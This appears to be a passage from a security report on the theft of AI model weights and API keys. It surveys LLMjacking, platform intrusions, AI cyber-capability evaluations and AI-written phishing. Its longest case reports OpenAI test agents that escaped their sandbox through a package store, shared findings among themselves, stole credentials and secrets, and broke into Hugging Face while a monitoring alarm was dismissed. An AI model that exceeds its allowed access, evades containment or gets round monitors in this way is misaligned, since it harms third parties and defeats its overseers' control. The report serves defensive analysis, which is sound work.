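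Wiz tracked two keys stolen through a hosting platform, and Infobae reported the timing. Within 30 minutes of each theft, somebody tested the key with a single request. The first key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. On the fourth day, traffic jumped to 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The second key lay almost unused for a week before about 1.7 million calls arrived in 13 hours, or 36 a second. Together, the calls cost more than $100,000 at list prices. Cancelling the keys in the days before these surges would have prevented almost all of the loss, but the owners would have had to notice one odd request.

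The theft at Fireworks was part of a larger wave. By mid-November, Wiz had counted 15 platforms for AI developers that had reported security incidents since the start of October, although it found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group for all of them. The best-documented case after Fireworks is the intrusion at Railway, which hosts applications. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that the intruder got in on 20 October through a previously unreported flaw. The flaw gave the intruder a credential meant for a few routine tasks, but another internal system wrongly accepted it for much more. With that access, the intruder copied Railway's source code, found a configuration mistake, and reached a machine that could decrypt customers' secrets. The intrusion affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

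Railway had encrypted the secrets, but encryption didn't protect them, just as it wouldn't protect weights on a server that can decrypt them. The intruder also searched the database for settings with names matching AI providers' keys, which is unusually direct evidence that the intruder wanted those keys.

### Why access pays faster than weights

A thief can make money from a stolen API key the same day. They don't need any hardware, because the provider runs the model and bills the victim. Buyers already exist, and the average price of AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026, according to @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026), a Japanese summary of an earlier Google report. Google expects criminals to favour this kind of theft, known as LLMjacking, over cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency, according to Infosecurity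 Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

Suppose a group steals a 1 TB model instead and wants to sell access to it. With 80 GB of memory on each GPU, it needs at least 13 to hold the weights, or in practice two servers with eight each. At $2 per GPU per hour, running all 16 for a 30-day month costs

16 × 2 × 24 × 30 = $23,040.

At Jet Night's price of $60, the group would need 384 subscribers to cover this cost, and 16 GPUs may not serve that many people well. The group would also need someone who can get the model running, and would have to advertise the service without alerting the developer.

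Criminals can also steal computing power. LB.ua describes groups that break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models there. In a case Mandiant investigated, an intruder used a victim's cloud account to request a larger GPU quota and ran several large machines at the victim's expense. The cost of hardware is therefore a smaller obstacle for a criminal than for an honest company, though the other obstacles remain.

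Stolen weights keep working after the victim discovers the theft, unlike stolen keys. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and cancelled their keys. If AI providers learn to detect stolen keys within minutes, reselling access will become less profitable, and stealing weights will become more attractive by comparison.

Some buyers may also want to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of prompts and training another model on the answers. This usually produces a weaker copy, but it doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems. Railway suspects, but hasn't established, that its customers' keys ended up with people doing this.

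In April 2026, a Discord group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users, through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that the group used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks. The group could send prompts and read the answers, but the weights stayed on the provider's servers, so Anthropic could end the access by closing that route. The case shows demand for a model that ordinary customers couldn't use. Such a model has far fewer access keys to steal, so a criminal who wants it badly has more reason to consider stealing the weights.

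### Why no theft has been confirmed

One explanation for the lack of confirmed thefts is that the defences around weights have worked. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI fits this explanation, since the hacker reportedly did not reach the systems that held the models. As weights become more valuable and companies guard them more carefully, an intruder in the office network should find them harder to reach.

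But an intrusion tests the protection of weights only if the intruder tries to reach them, and none of these cases is known to include a failed attempt. Defences did poorly when researchers attacked three companies that host models for others. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how Wiz's researchers uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP and broke out of the containers, the software barriers that separate one customer's programs from another's. They reached confidential customer data at all three companies and found millions of files, including private models, across the platforms. The companies fixed the flaws, and none of them was a frontier developer, but a criminal group with the same skills could have copied some of those models.

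There is stronger evidence that most criminals wanted something other than model weights. Railway's intruder searched for AI keys by name. The ShadowRay attackers controlled machines used for AI work and installed cryptocurrency miners on them (also reported in Ferra.ru's *Крупнейшая ИИ-платформа подверглась атаке*). On Wiz's decoy servers, intruders searched the memory of running LiteLLM programs for the master key (eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*). Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists stealing credentials from memory among the main techniques it observed. The decoys presumably didn't contain a valuable model, so they can't show whether those intruders would have taken one.

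According to @IT, Google found that spies and data-theft groups do target companies' own models and training data. The intruders at Fireworks also took more than keys. Even a group that broke in for something else may find it easy to copy a model file, and it can look for a buyer later.

A third possibility is that thefts have happened without anyone noticing or announcing them. The effect of all three explanations can be put in one formula. Suppose criminals make *n* serious attempts to steal weights, each succeeds with probability *q*, and each success becomes public with probability *d*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the public record stays empty is

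(1 − *q* × *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose *d* is 50%. If defences are good (*q* = 10%) and criminals try 20 times, the chance of no confirmed thefts is 36%. If defences are poor (*q* = 80%) and criminals try only once, it is 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show that having no confirmed thefts can be more likely with weak defences and few attempts than with strong defences and many attempts. Nobody has published the number of attempts, so the lack of confirmed thefts can't be used to estimate how well the baseline protects weights from a group that wants them.

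## How far AI tools raise what attackers can do

If AI makes break-ins cheaper, more criminals can afford a serious attempt to steal model weights. RAND's experts scored attackers in 2024. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, reports that the best AI models at that time could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. In RAND's scores, crime syndicates outdo lone professionals most clearly at bribing or threatening staff, finding unknown software flaws, getting in through suppliers, and widening their access after entry. AI could supply the skill and working hours for the technical attacks, but it can't give a lone criminal an employee willing to take a bribe.

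### Simulated attacks on a company network

AISI built a practice network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI published the results of ten attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected users. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also reported on Cooling Tower, a second practice network with industrial control systems.

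| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |

With only ten attempts per version, a gap as wide as three completions against six would appear by chance in about a third of such comparisons, even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the models' performance was still improving as they approached that limit.

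These networks were much easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The models started with access, so they never faced a login check. No defenders were watching, and the models weren't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, and says it can't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

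The lack of defenders matters most when an attacker tries again. If three in ten attempts succeed, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. If each attempt uses all 100 million tokens, at an assumed price of $5 per million, five attempts cost $2,500, a quarter of the budget RAND assumes for a professional opportunist. On a defended network, however, the first failed attempt might lead defenders to remove the intruder and fix the vulnerability.

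The test also requires far less work than what RAND calls a syndicate operation, in which ten experienced people work for months. A single professional could do the test's 20 hours of work in three days, and RAND's opportunist has several weeks. The results suggest that a model can replace some of that professional's labour, at least where nobody is defending.

But the models are improving quickly. AISI also measures the longest hacking task, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin. AISI warns that it has too few long tasks to tell whether a faster trend has begun, as only six take an expert eight hours or more.

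Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by AI developers, told the US Congress that the latest models show no sudden jump in capability. He bases this partly on a test of general programming and partly on a two-year record of AI systems finding previously unknown flaws (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). AISI's measurements are more relevant to break-ins, and they show a jump, though possibly a temporary one.

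Criminals can't rent these models at full strength, because the developers block many hacking requests and ban accounts. Open-weight models have no such limits once someone removes their safeguards. If the best open-weight model trails the frontier by eight months, and the 4.7-month doubling holds, it can handle tasks about 30% as long as the frontier model can. That is a large handicap, but open-weight models would reach today's frontier in eight months. Meserole adds that some developers train models on the answers of stronger ones, which transfers the abilities without the safeguards, and then release the new models openly.

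### Phishing emails written by AI

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested AI-written phishing on 101 volunteers in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They compared four kinds of email and counted how many recipients clicked the link:

- arbitrary phishing emails, not tailored to the recipient: 12%
- emails by human experts: 54%
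- emails that AI researched and wrote on its own: 54%
- AI emails that a person then checked and improved: 56%.

Emails written by AI and by experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients, far more than the untailored emails did. With an average of about 25 people per group, the margin of error on the 54% figures is roughly 20 percentage points, so the study can't show that AI and experts are equally good. It also measured clicks, not stolen passwords. The more important implication is that AI lowers the cost of tailored emails, because an expert has to research each victim and a program can do this for 2,000 employees.

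The effect on a company depends on the login method. In the earlier example, criminals sent 100 phishing messages to employees who logged in with text-message codes. Each employee had a 4% chance of entering a password, and the criminals had a 62% chance of at least one successful login. If tailored emails tripled that 4% to 12%, the chance of a successful login would rise to 95%. With FIDO keys and no weaker fallback, the chance would stay near zero.

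### Three researchers and OpenAI's code

In the summer of 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share their work. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how they did it. They began with OpenAI's user forum, which runs on Discourse, a program that processes uploaded images with a free tool. The tool had a serious flaw that its makers had fixed about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix.

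The researchers' first attack program, written with Claude Opus 4.8, worked on their own copy of the forum. It failed on OpenAI's because of a protection that places a program's data at random positions in memory. The researchers quickly got past that protection with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released the next day. They then found a mistake in the single sign-on system that handled employees' forum accounts and also controlled access to OpenAI's internal tools. They reached the code through one employee's account.

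Two baseline controls failed here: patching and the configuration of single sign-on. OpenAI could have installed every Discourse update on time and still had the flaw, because it was in a component that Discourse had not updated. To protect against such flaws, a company has to either track the components inside its suppliers' software or isolate its public forum so that a break-in there gives no access to other systems. Single sign-on should never have been configured so that an attacker could reach the code through an employee's forum account.

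Placing data at random locations in memory is a common protection that raises the skill an attacker needs. It held for about a day, until a better model supplied that skill. Deutscher's account doesn't suggest that OpenAI noticed the intrusion on its own, but the company released a fix within 14 hours of the researchers' report.

The case suggests that a small, skilled team can now work much faster. It doesn't show what a beginner could do with the same model, because the three people involved were specialists who find flaws professionally, not opportunists. The files included what the Wall Street Journal's sources called "algorithmic secrets", but there is no indication that the account could also open the weights.

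### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

A few weeks later, the public learned of a larger intrusion, in which nobody had directed the attacker's steps. OpenAI was testing whether models could find and exploit software flaws, using a test called ExploitGym. It had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had placed the models in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Many agents (copies of a model working on their own) went looking for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

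OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

1. On 26 June, agents exploited an unknown flaw in an internal store of software packages and became its administrators. They started from a login that many research jobs shared.
2. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm because agents were scanning the network. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it didn't need to stop.
3. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package store made it unavailable. Staff found an unauthorised account, rebuilt the store, and removed the shared login from new jobs. Tests resumed on 7 July.
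4. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store. Two days later, one found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset.
5. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrator access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

The agents shared discoveries on an improvised message board inside the package store, so one agent's success helped the others. OpenAI says two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that was trained to be persistent and did most of the work.

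Several ordinary controls worked in one place and failed in another:

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | One Hugging Face machine's login was refused when an agent tried to read wider secrets, but other stolen logins opened whole groups of machines |
| Separate logins | Many OpenAI jobs shared one login, and the agents turned it into administrator access |
| Blocked internet access | It stopped a direct connection, so the agents went through the package store |
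| Patching | The package store's flaws had no patch yet, but on 19 July agents also used a recent, publicly known flaw in Linux |
| A central store for secrets | Agents with stolen cloud credentials read 956 of OpenAI's secrets |
| Monitoring | The June alarm was correct, but staff let the test continue |

The secrets store did not stop the agents, because they controlled accounts that had permission to open it. Encrypted weights can fail in the same way. The agents also stole a key for joining Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which is supposed to keep outsiders away from its code. They connected an outside machine to the VPN and used it to download code.

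Hugging Face regarded the individual weaknesses, including overly broad access and long-lived credentials, as familiar. It wrote that a capable human could have exploited the same flaws, according to passages from its timeline that skybrian collected in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The difference was the volume of activity. The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which led nowhere, and the successful route was hard to see among the failures. At one minute per action, a person would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read the record.

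Hugging Face detected the attack using a language model that sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. The break-in happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day. The agents' last recorded action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

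OpenAI took longer to understand what was happening. It learned of Hugging Face's incident when Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. On 19 July, an alarm about unusual account activity had sounded at 12:03. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, less than three hours later, and at 17:34 they solved the test task, which was their actual goal. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37. A response within six hours would be respectable against a human intruder, but it was too slow to stop these agents from reading the secrets or solving the task.

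Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The June alarm is known mainly from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI commissioned an analysis from two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A company attacked from outside can't use this method because it doesn't see the attacker's reasoning.

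The only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets apparently connected with the test, according to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). This probably reflects the agents' goal more than the limits of their access. They had administrator access on several groups of machines, and a thief with the same access who was looking for customers' private models might have found some.

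OpenAI doesn't report that the agents accessed its own model weights. But after the incident, it moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, deleted the copies from their original research locations, and began changing the keys. Before SL3, RAND doesn't fully require developers to store weights centrally and keep few copies.

A criminal group couldn't have bought this attack in July, because the main model was unreleased and ran without safeguards, and OpenAI paid for the computing. But if the progress AISI measured continues, the models criminals can get may be only months behind such a model. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents and calls this a "credible near-term threat" to companies.

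### What criminals have done so far

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for ways in, helped choose which data to take, and studied victims' finances to set the ransom. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The report also describes a seller with little technical skill who used Claude to build ransomware and offered it for $400 to $1,200.

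In both cases AI did work that a criminal would otherwise have had to learn to do or pay someone else to do. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that relatively unskilled criminals were making money this way. The attacker with 17 victims fits RAND's description of an opportunist better than its description of a syndicate, because the extra labour from AI went into reaching more victims. Anthropic knows about these attackers because they used its service, so its reports can't cover what others do with open-weight models on their own machines.

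A newer case shows how little time an attack may take. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* summarises an intrusion that Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026, made through a known flaw in Marimo, a program for analysing data. In under an hour, the intruder collected two cloud credentials, used them to get a login key from a secrets store, and copied a database. Sysdig, observing from outside, judged that an AI agent ran everything after the initial entry, though a well-prepared script might also be fast. Either way, an AI company that needed 50 minutes to close an account would have had almost no time to spare.

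The tests and cases suggest that AI can let one skilled person do technical work that used to need a small team. They don't yet show that an unskilled person can break into a well-defended company, and none of them involves a criminal using AI to reach a frontier developer's weights.

### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can automate their work too. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026) summarises an AI agent's attempt to slip malicious code into free software published by Datadog, which sells monitoring tools. Datadog uses language models to review about 10,000 proposed changes a week, and the first alert came a few seconds after the agent submitted its change. At Hugging Face, AI analysis of the attack took hours instead of the usual days.

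The defender also has some advantages that the attacker's AI can't copy. A company can have a model search its own code and settings for flaws before anyone else sees them, and it knows what normal activity looks like. But somebody still has to install the patch, possibly while a training run is using the machines, and an attacker can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

Model providers' safeguards can favour the attacker. When Hugging Face gave records of the attack to commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from intruders. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It advises others to have such a model tested and ready. Running the model locally would also keep stolen credentials out of an outside provider's records, and an AI company already has the hardware to do so.

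### Controls that lose value and controls that don't

Faster attackers do the most damage where a control gives a person hours or days to act. SL2's 21-day deadline for patching servers is the clearest example. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers patched evenly over 21 days, an exploit on day 5 left about 6,100 server-days at risk. If AI helps someone write the exploit by day 1, that rises to about 9,500. With the same day 1 exploit, a company that patches evenly over three days would have about 670 server-days at risk. AI therefore makes the 21-day deadline less protective, which makes it more valuable to patch faster than the deadline requires.

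Manual log review, which is all SL2 requires, loses even more of its value. Someone who reads the log every Monday would have found the Hugging Face intrusion only after the agents had become administrators. Stopping a theft this fast requires automatic alarms on the log, and probably a rule that suspends the account before a person has looked. Alarms aren't enough when staff have a plausible reason to dismiss them, as the June alarm at OpenAI showed.

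AI tools also weaken controls that rely on an intruder's limited patience. A forgotten copy of the weights or an old key in a script may have been safe because no human would search thousands of folders for it, but an AI agent can easily do so. Short-lived credentials still make old leaks useless, but they don't stop an attack that finishes before they expire.

Other controls don't depend on speed. A FIDO key won't work on a fake site, whether a person or a program built it, and no foreseeable AI can guess a 128-bit encryption key. An account without permission to read the weights can't read them, however fast the attacker works. A limit on outgoing data slows the copying regardless of the attacker's skill.

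These controls can still have flaws, and AI is good at finding them. OpenAI's sandbox correctly blocked direct internet access, but the agents got out through a package store that the designers had allowed. The faster attackers can find such exceptions, the fewer a company can safely allow. If a company removes an unnecessary connection or permission, it no longer has to notice its misuse in time. OpenAI also recommends several independent controls for each goal, so that one unknown flaw isn't enough to get through. RAND asks for two independent layers of security only at SL3.
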